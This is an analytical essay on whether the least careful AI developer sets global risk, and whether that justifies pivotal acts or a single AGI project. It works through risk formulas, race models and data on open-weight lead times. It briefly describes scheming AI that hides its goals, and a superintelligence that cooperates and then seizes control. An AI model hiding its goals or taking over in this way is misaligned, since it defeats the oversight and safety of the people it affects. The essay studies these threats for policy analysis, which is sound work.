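# The weakest-link argument for pivotal acts and a single AGI project

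## What the weakest-link claim says and what it has been used to justify

The weakest-link claim is that the least careful developer able to build dangerous AI largely sets the risk for the whole world. A developer here is any company, government or group that trains its own advanced AI models. Economists know the pattern from Jack Hirshleifer's model of public goods, in which the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets. In AI policy, the claim matters mostly because some people conclude from it that one actor must gain the power to stop all the others. Candidates include a company with a very capable AI, a national government, an alliance and a new international body.

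Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such an AI might hide its goals until it can act on them, which researchers call scheming. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes one feared version, in which a superintelligent system cooperates at first and then suddenly takes over. A developer can test a scheming AI and find nothing wrong, so the least careful developer may not know that it is the least careful.

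### The argument in five steps

The route from the weakest-link claim to a single controlling power runs as follows.

1. One developer's failure can harm everyone.
2. Developers differ in care, and more of them become able to build dangerous AI over time.
3. A careful developer's own safety does not protect the world from a careless one.
4. Persuasion, norms and ordinary regulation will not bring the careless up to standard in time.
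5. So some actor must gain the power to stop the rest.

Steps 1 to 3 state the problem, and step 5 follows only if step 4 is true. Someone can accept that a single bad laboratory could kill people in every country, and that laboratories differ a great deal, and still think that licensing, liability and treaties will bring the worst laboratories up to standard. That person would see a serious problem but no case for a controlling power.

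Step 1 requires an AI whose harm nobody can contain. Most failures of AI products do not meet this condition. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, for example, harms mainly the people who rely on it. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* describes one way that uncontainable harm could happen. The essay was written after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the argument to be set out as premises and a conclusion, and it concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. Suppose such a system pursues a goal that gives human survival no weight. People might interfere with it, and they use resources that it could put to other ends, so for most goals it has a reason to kill everyone if it finds an easy and reliable way. Many experts do not expect anything like this. Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for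 the view that AI will take over much human work without causing extinction or giving one actor military supremacy. Anyone who holds this view can reject the argument at step 1, at least where the harm is human extinction.

Step 2 claims both that developers differ in how careful they are and that the ability to build dangerous AI will spread. The argument needs both claims, because if only the two or three most careful developers could ever build dangerous AI, differences in care among everyone else would not matter. *An artificially structured argument* argues that the least informed and least safety-conscious people will build systems with dangerous incentives simply by not trying to prevent those incentives, and that once access is wide, someone will eventually run a powerful AGI without safeguards.

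Step 3 has an exception, which is the subject of much of the later dispute. A careful developer's AI could protect outsiders, but only if the developer used it outside its own laboratory, either to strengthen their defences or to find and disable dangerous systems elsewhere. Using it this way may begin to look like step 5.

Step 5 also makes an unstated assumption that the controlling actor can control the advanced AI that is supposed to give it power. *An artificially structured argument* predicts that, without breakthroughs, even the most safety-conscious developers will fail to control their AI, at least if it is powerful enough to stop the other developers. Amadori and colleagues find that experts disagree about this. Those who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world assume that its operators will keep it under control, while those who expect extinction deny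 that anyone is on track to do so. So a person could accept steps 1 to 4 and still think that the remedy in step 5 is unavailable, or that attempting it is the most likely way to cause the disaster.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The idea that one agency might solve problems that many cannot predates today's leading AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published informal remarks on it in 2002 and wrote them up in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

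Bostrom's definition of a singleton is much broader than "world government". A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had come to follow. Bostrom allows that a singleton might contain many different independent people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal state does. All the versions can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also thought that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, and that trying to create one by force against powerful opponents could itself be dangerous.

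Step 5 requires less than this. An agency that could stop dangerous AI training everywhere but had no say over taxes or territory would satisfy it. However, an agency with that much power over every government might not stay so narrow.

One path to a singleton in Bostrom's 2005 note is technological: an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the relevant chapter, defines this as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The holder of such an advantage may or may not go on to create a singleton. The United States alone had atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not create one, though whether its monopoly amounted to a decisive strategic advantage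 is open to argument.

Whether anyone gets such an advantage depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. According to Grace's summary of the book, leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. A lead of a few months matters little when progress is slow, but if AI progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts only slightly behind may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

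Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting view to the same guide, doubted that a small group would get that far. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain by selling them, and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. By his estimate, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. On the same reckoning, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredfold rise, so the objection is weaker against larger projects, and weaker still against one backed by a large state. Grace adds that even enormously capable AI need not give anyone a decisive advantage. If its developer sells copies to many buyers with different aims, the AI may do most of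 the world's work while no single party controls it.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, whose argument does not depend on AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black one so far to luck rather than careful policy.

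His main illustration is a history in which a nuclear weapon can be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the discovery independently, and no government could have removed all the world's glass and metal. Millions of people would have had the means to destroy a city, and some would have done it.

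Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that almost everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.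 He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Easy nuclear weapons would be dangerous because anybody could use them. A race to build superintelligence fits a different category in Bostrom's scheme, in which a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something ruinous. Competition could leave the leading developer with a choice between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Bostrom illustrates this with an altered episode from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders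 would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not.

In that story, an American team with no reckless members takes the risk because they expect someone less careful to take it anyway. This makes the weakest-link problem worse than step 2 alone suggests, since the careless developer adds its own risk and also gives careful developers a reason to lower their standards.

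Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, and build effective global governance. He expects restricting technology to give only partial protection. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although giving up particular dangerous lines of research can make sense. Changing motives has a problem that bears directly on step 4. If one destructive person is enough to cause the disaster, reducing the number of such people from a thousand to five hundred achieves nothing. But nobody knows in advance how many it would take, so Bostrom guesses that halving the number would cut the risk from a technology available to everyone by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

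The same reasoning would count against persuading half of the careless AI developers, but only if there are many of them. Bostrom thinks shifting the attitudes of even a few dangerous actors could help a great deal if those actors are a handful of powerful states. Persuasion is therefore most likely to work while few developers can build dangerous AI, and step 4 becomes more plausible as their number grows.

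His paper supports steps 3 and 4 more directly when it discusses voluntary caution. A first developer that proceeds carefully helps little if an "onrush of incautious actors" follows with the same technology, unless something has stabilised the world first. Appeals for restraint may also fail when the risk-taker keeps the profit or prestige and everyone shares the danger. International agreement could solve this, but it takes time to explain the need, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. *An artificially structured argument* forecasts that at most five years, and possibly only a few months, will be available after developers see how to build AGI. Someone who expects decades has much less reason to accept step 4.

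The nuclear record, Bostrom's main evidence on coordination, can be read as a failure or a success. Decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, even though all sides acknowledged the danger. Yet when he wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one, partly because of treaties and anti-proliferation work. Ordinary diplomacy therefore did a good deal to limit the number of actors who could cause a nuclear disaster, which matters most for a weakest-link problem, although the difficulty of making fissile material also helped. Bostrom also mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that dealt successfully with ozone depletion.

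That leaves policing and governance. As an example of sufficient policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. At about 140 dollars per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, not counting its effect on political freedom. Such surveillance addresses individuals but does much less about governments that have their own reasons to race, and it may even worsen conflict between them. The remedy for governments is global governance, meaning the ability to make every state comply when the stakes are extreme. Establishing it is hard, but once it exists, Bostrom says, the solution is "trivial": prohibit the destructive use and inspect.

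His paper does not judge overall whether the world should build either capacity, but one remark in it brings the hypothesis close to step 5. As far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, the required governance could come equally well from strong multilateral institutions or from one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. So the Vulnerable World Hypothesis gives a reason to want somebody to be able to stop a ruinous project anywhere, but no reason to prefer a particular country or company.

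### The plans drawn from step 5

People who accept step 5 disagree about who should hold the power and how to get it. One proposal is a pivotal act, a single large action that uses a powerful AI to prevent all other developers from building AI that destroys the world. *An artificially structured argument* treats this as the obvious use for a first AGI, if building one makes sense at all, and Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a well-known case for it in his essay "AGI Ruin". Another proposal is a single national project, which would merge a country's AI developers into one government-led organisation and so remove the careless ones in that country.

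In a dominance strategy, a country gains a decisive strategic advantage first, then uses it to stop or control rival projects abroad. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must win the race to superintelligence because those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Amadori and colleagues distinguish a version that relies on military force, or the threat of it, from one in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and then uses diplomatic pressure to bring other countries into a non-proliferation agreement. The remaining plan is an international single project, in which many governments jointly run the only organisation allowed to build AGI.

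A national project alone does not meet the requirement in step 5, because it does not restrict foreign developers. Its supporters also need either a dominance strategy or an international agreement.

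## How risk adds up across many developers

The weakest-link claim takes its name from Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer considered other possibilities. In his main example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island.

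### Hirshleifer's three rules

Under the sum rule, protection depends on the total of all contributions, under the weakest-link rule on the smallest, and under the best-shot rule on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city under attack. Its defence might depend on the total work builders put into one wall, on the height of that wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the tallest.

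Each rule fits some part of AI safety. Money and staff for shared safety research add up roughly as the sum rule assumes. A discovery fits the best-shot rule. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect scheming and publishes it, every developer can use the best method anyone found, though none has to. Avoiding a disaster that nobody can contain looks more like the island, because one bad failure is enough to cause it.

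The rule also affects how much people contribute. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets may provide too little AI safety because each company pays for its own precautions while everyone benefits, which tempts companies to free-ride on one another. Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be worst under the best-shot rule and mildest under the weakest-link rule, since an islander who neglects his dyke gets flooded along with his neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in experimental games based on the three rules.

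A two-player game that Brooks takes from an economics textbook shows why. A player who contributes gives up 1, and each player receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. Each therefore gains 1 if both contribute, but a player who contributes alone loses 1. Neither has a reason to hold back if the other is going to contribute, so cooperation fails only if they do not trust each other to do so.

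This is more encouraging than the usual story about careless AI developers, but it relies on the islander knowing how high his dyke is and gaining no advantage over his neighbours by building a low one. A developer with a scheming AI may not know that anything is wrong, and a developer in a race may pull ahead by spending less on safety.

The strict weakest-link rule also counts only the worst contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to Hirshleifer's original paper, gives the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets. Fifty dykes of equal height therefore protect the island as well as two of that height. But if each AI developer has its own chance of causing a disaster, fifty equally careful developers are less safe than two, and calculating their combined risk requires a different formula.

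### Total risk from independent developers

Let p₁ be the chance that developer 1 causes a catastrophe that nobody can contain over a fixed period, such as the next ten years. Let p₂ be the same chance for developer 2, and so on up to pₙ for developer n. A developer that will probably never manage to build dangerous AI has a low p, however careless it is.

Suppose the failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Developer 1 avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p₁, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The world has a catastrophe if at least one of them fails, so:

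total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In a hypothetical example, five careful developers each have a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one careless developer has a 20% risk. The chance that all six avoid catastrophe is 0.99⁵ × 0.8, or about 76.1%, so the total risk is about 23.9%.

| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Halve the risk of all five careful developers | 22.0% |
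| Halve the risk of the careless developer | 14.4% |
| Remove the careless developer | 4.9% |

The weakest-link claim describes this example well. Doubling the safety of five of the six laboratories achieves very little, because almost all the available improvement comes from making the sixth safer.

Each percentage point of the careless developer's risk adds only slightly more to the total than a point of anyone else's. Cutting its risk from 20% to 19% lowers the total by about 0.95 points, compared with about 0.77 for a one-point cut to a careful developer's risk. The careless developer accounts for most of the total risk because it has twenty points to cut, while the other five developers have only five points between them.

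Under the same formula, fifty developers, each with a 1% risk, produce a total risk of 39.5%, well above the first example, although none of them is careless. Removing one developer lowers the total only to 38.9%. Bringing every developer up to the standard of the best would change nothing, because they are all equally safe. The total falls substantially only if there are far fewer developers or if all of them become safer. Halving all fifty risks, for instance, lowers it to 22.2%.

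When the individual risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum. Independent AI risks therefore combine more like Hirshleifer's sum rule than his weakest-link rule. The least careful developer mostly determines the total only if its risk is much greater than everyone else's combined. About twenty-two developers with a 1% risk each are together as dangerous as one with a 20% risk.

The same arithmetic applies when one developer takes repeated risks. A single project that trains fifty AI systems in succession, with an independent 1% risk each time, also has a total risk of 39.5%. Having fewer developers helps only to the extent that it reduces the number of dangerous attempts or makes each one safer.

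### Failures with a shared cause

In practice, developers' failures are unlikely to be independent. Many developers train their models in similar ways, and a flaw in a shared technique could cause them all to fail. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives an example of such a flaw from nuclear weapons. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb wrongly thought that lithium-7, an isotope in its fuel, was nearly inert, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had calculated. Any other team working from the same physics would probably have made the same mistake.

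If each developer's risk stays the same, the total risk is lower when their failures share a cause. Suppose each of the fifty developers has a 1% risk, all from one possible flaw in a common method. All fifty fail if the flaw exists, and otherwise none do, so the total risk is 1%, compared with 39.5% for independent failures. If half of each developer's risk comes from the shared flaw and the other half is independent, the total is about 22.7%.

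The total risk cannot be lower than the largest single risk. In the six-developer example, it equals this minimum of 20% if the careless developer fails whenever a careful one would. Halving the careful developers' risks then does not change the total, and the strict weakest-link rule holds.

When developers are likely to fail for the same reasons, the total risk depends less on how many there are and more on how careless the least careful one is. Merging fifty equally careful developers doesn't reduce the risk if they would all have failed for the same reason, since the merged project would probably use the same method. Merging still helps if it replaces a careless developer's standards with better ones.

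Designers of safety systems usually worry that shared causes make disaster more likely. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose four layers of defence against harm from networks of AI agents, and expect the combination to be robust enough if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. A disaster gets through only when every layer fails. Four layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail once in 10,000 times if they are independent, but one time in ten if a shared flaw causes all their failures. With developers, a single failure is enough for a disaster, so overlap between their failures makes disasters rarer. But when a disaster does happen, the overlap may leave no unaffected developer to help.

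### Failures that others can contain

Brooks's main objection to the island example is that a worried owner can build a dyke around his own land. He imagines a square island divided equally between two owners. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and walling off his half requires a third side along the boundary. This costs him half as much again, but water that gets over his neighbour's low dyke can no longer reach him. It is also wasteful, because the owners build five sides in total even if they share the inner wall. If they had agreed on a height, four would have protected the whole island.

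The AI equivalent is defence against other people's AI, such as better computer security. If others have a chance k of containing any given failure, each developer's risk of an uncontained catastrophe falls from p to p(1 − k). With k at 50%, the total risk in the six-developer example falls from 23.9% to 12.2%, and with k at 75% it falls to 6.2%. The careless developer still accounts for most of the remaining risk.

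A moderately good defence would therefore help more than halving the careless developer's risk would. But k probably varies a lot between kinds of failure. It may be high for an AI that helps criminals break into banks and close to zero for a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, which is the kind of failure in step 1 of the argument.

### Risks that rise with competition

In the calculations so far, each developer's risk has not depended on what the others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. If competition doubled every risk in the six-developer example, the total would rise from 23.9% to 45.8%. Removing the careless developer would then lower the total to 9.6%, or to 4.9% if the others also stopped racing and their risks returned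 to 1% each.

Whether competition has this effect, and whether more competitors make it worse, depends on what developers gain by cutting corners. Several formal models of this question give partly conflicting results.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

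The model assumes that teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is an additional risk ε of disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

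(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e). It falls as µ rises, because a high µ means that ability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At full enmity (e = 1), the three formulas give these risks of disaster. Each cell shows the risk for two teams, then for five.

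| Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| 4 | 0%, 20% | 8%, 33% | 23%, 45% |
| 8 | 0%, 0% | 2.1%, 1.6% | 12%, 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception in the table, at µ = 8, occurs because teams that know only their own capability take risks only when it is low, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. In this model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, whereas a leader who can see a close rival has a reason to skimp on safety. Lower enmity helps considerably. With µ at 1 and no team informed, halving enmity reduces the risk from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five.

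In this model, only the winner's safety level counts. A careless team that loses the race does no harm, so the model is not a weakest-link one, although carelessness improves a team's chance of winning. The team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is worth having.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions for a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

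exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, the outcome is a coin toss whatever the states do. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62% of the time if m is 5 and over 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners helps more when small leads matter. Decisiveness also changes how information affects risk. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and race harder. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, also finds that a state that is behind sometimes does not use a risky technology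 unless it catches up with the leader. This happens when the competitors are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper gives one historical case for each combination of secrecy or openness and a large or small gap. These cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test it.

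In the part of their model most relevant to the weakest-link claim, the loser's precautions also affect safety, for example because both states run dangerous tests during the race. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, because some of the benefit of each state's precautions goes to its rival. At full enmity, with neither state informed about capabilities, moving from counting only the winner's precautions to weighting both states equally halves each state's chosen safety level, unless both were already at the maximum. A state that fears disaster more than its rival does will also take fewer precautions when facing a reckless rival than when facing a cautious one. Still, with an average, one state's care can partly make up for the other's neglect, which it couldn't do if safety depended only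 on the less careful state.

Polborn's model follows the strict weakest-link rule. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its AI, and looser restrictions make the AI stronger. An AI causes a catastrophe if its restrictions are looser than some threshold, which is unknown but the same for everyone. The player with the loosest restrictions therefore determines everyone's risk. If a catastrophe happens, each player loses 1. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and a parameter α sets how much the competition favours those with stronger AIs.

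In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some are much more worried about catastrophe than others. A player that is more careful than the least careful one can relax to that player's level without adding to the risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. Whether a given level is stable depends only on the most reckless player, the one that values the prize most. Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest-link problems no longer holds, because restraint now sets a player back in the race. If α is high enough, all players abandon restraint entirely, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

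In the safest equilibrium of Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe falls as the number of players rises, which contradicts the earlier model. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and risk rises in proportion to looseness, then with α at 3 the risk is 6.7% for two players, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. With α at 30, it is 41.7%, 32.0% and 21.1%. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody shows any restraint.

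The two models' results differ because they treat the harm from cutting corners differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. More rivals make winning less likely, so each team has less reason to worry about its own precautions. In Polborn's model, the least cautious player endangers everyone, including itself, whether or not it would have won. More rivals do not reduce that danger, but they make a slight gain in strength less likely to decide the contest. The players in this model also all face the same threshold, so adding players does not add separate chances of failure, as adding independent developers would.

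Which model fits AI better depends on whether the first developer to succeed can prevent the others from causing a disaster later. If it can, the risk depends on the winner's safety. If several developers will operate powerful AI side by side, Polborn's assumption is more realistic. The choice of model matters for partial mergers because reducing five rivals to two lowers the risk in most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases but raises it in Polborn's, where two is the worst possible number. National projects in two hostile countries would leave two such rivals.

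In Polborn's model, a lone developer takes no risk, partly because strength is useful only against rivals. A real lone developer might still hurry for profit, prestige or new medicines. None of these models uses data from actual AI developers, so they are better evidence about which conditions make a race dangerous than about how large the danger is.

### Comparing one project with many developers

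Replacing many developers with one project removes their separate risks and adds the project's own. Let s now stand for the chance that the project's AI causes a catastrophe, and c for the added political risk, such as the chance that whoever runs the project seizes power. If the two are independent and equally bad, the project is safer only if

1 − (1 − s)(1 − c) < T

where T is the total risk with many developers. Rearranging gives the largest political risk at which the project is still worthwhile: c must be below (T − s)/(1 − s).

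In the six-developer example, T is 23.9%, so if the project's failure risk is 5%, c must stay under about 20%. This limit depends heavily on the assumptions about the alternative.

| Situation with many developers | T | c must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 1% and one at 20%, independent | 23.9% | 19.9% |
| The same six, with fully overlapping failures | 20.0% | 15.8% |
| The same six, if others contain half of all failures | 12.2% | 7.6% |
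| Fifty at 1%, independent | 39.5% | 36.3% |

How much political risk (c) the project can accept also depends on its own risk of causing an AI catastrophe (s). If the project is only as careful as its least careful member, s is 20% and c must be below 4.9%. Any remaining risk from developers outside the project's reach lowers the limit on c too. If that risk is 5% and s is also 5%, c must be below 15.7%. Someone who considers a political disaster half as bad as an AI catastrophe can accept twice the political risk, and someone who considers it worse than an AI catastrophe can accept less.

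The test also needs a fair value for T, which depends on step 4 of the argument. A value of 23.9% assumes that the careless developer's risk will stay at 20% unless somebody takes control. If licensing or liability reduced that risk to 10%, T would be 14.4% and the limit on c, the single project's political risk, would fall to 9.9%. If they reduced it to 1%, the same as each of the other developers, T would be 5.9%, and a single project with a 5% risk of its own would be safer only if c were below 1%.

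## How soon less careful developers catch up with a careful one

The calculations so far used a fixed number of developers able to cause a catastrophe. In practice the number grows, as slower developers learn to build what the leader could build some months earlier. Lead time is how long the leading developer has before another matches its current capabilities. While a careful leader is the only developer able to build a given kind of dangerous AI, the risk from that AI depends on the leader alone. Once others catch up, the risk depends more and more on the least careful of them.

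If the weakest-link claim is right, a careful developer has to use its lead before a careless developer catches up. It might use that time to test its AI for longer, help other people defend themselves or persuade governments to act. Only the lead over careless developers matters for this purpose, so a company that is one month ahead of an equally careful rival and five months ahead of a careless one has five months.

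In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of one actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Nobody can check this directly, because no AI can yet destroy the world. But researchers can measure how long slower developers take to match the leaders' current models, and it is usually a few months.

### Measured gaps

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model on a common index of benchmark results to the open-weight model's release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's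 Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175.

The best open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly, so any single figure depends on when it was measured.

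Gaps are somewhat longer in cybersecurity, which matters more here than general ability because an AI that can break into computers is harder to contain. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and put them four to seven months behind. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

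The leading companies are closer still to one another. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general index in October, with Google's newest model and another recent Anthropic model tied just below them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

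OpenAI and Google are roughly level with Anthropic, and Moonshot, Amazon, DeepSeek and Z.ai are within about seven months of it on at least one measure, which makes six other companies in all. If the gaps were the same when someone first builds an AI able to destroy the world, Yudkowsky's five other developers would catch up in well under a year, sooner than the two years he allows.

It is hard to infer a gap in ability from a gap in months without knowing how fast ability is growing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). If the doubling time fell to two months,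 the same lag would mean tasks about 4.6 times as long. A leader whose AI greatly speeds up its own research could therefore gain a large advantage over a rival only a few months behind, as Bostrom expected.

In Mozilla's data, however, the gap is narrowing. The length of tasks that open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That is unlikely, because their developers progress quickly partly by copying the leaders, which helps less as they get closer.

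### Copies, thefts and unreleased models

All these figures compare public models. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a company uses its best AI internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead may be three months longer than the public comparison suggests, unless its followers also hold models back.

A thief who copies a model's weights matches the leader at once, without learning how to train such a model or keep it safe. A six-month lead over developers who train their own models then matters very little. A developer's lead therefore depends partly on its computer security, and a careful developer with poor security may be supplying careless ones with its models.

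Followers can also learn from a leader's models by legal or semi-legal means. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which usually costs much less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower progress at American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable models to distil from and worse models and algorithms to steal. If this is right, the leader partly controls the gap, and followers' present speed is a poor guide to how fast they would progress if the leaders stopped or made their models harder to copy.

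Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so models from different years shouldn't be compared on one fixed set. On an old test where the best models get nearly everything right, for example, followers will seem to catch up even if they are falling behind at harder work. Raschka uses an index designed for comparisons over time, which should reduce this problem.

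Matching the leader's score also does not give a model's owner the leader's power. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it, but running hundreds of thousands of copies still takes large data centres. If a harm needs only a few copies, the potential weak links grow from a handful of companies to everyone with suitable hardware as soon as the weights are released. The number stays much smaller for harm that needs an enormous number of copies.

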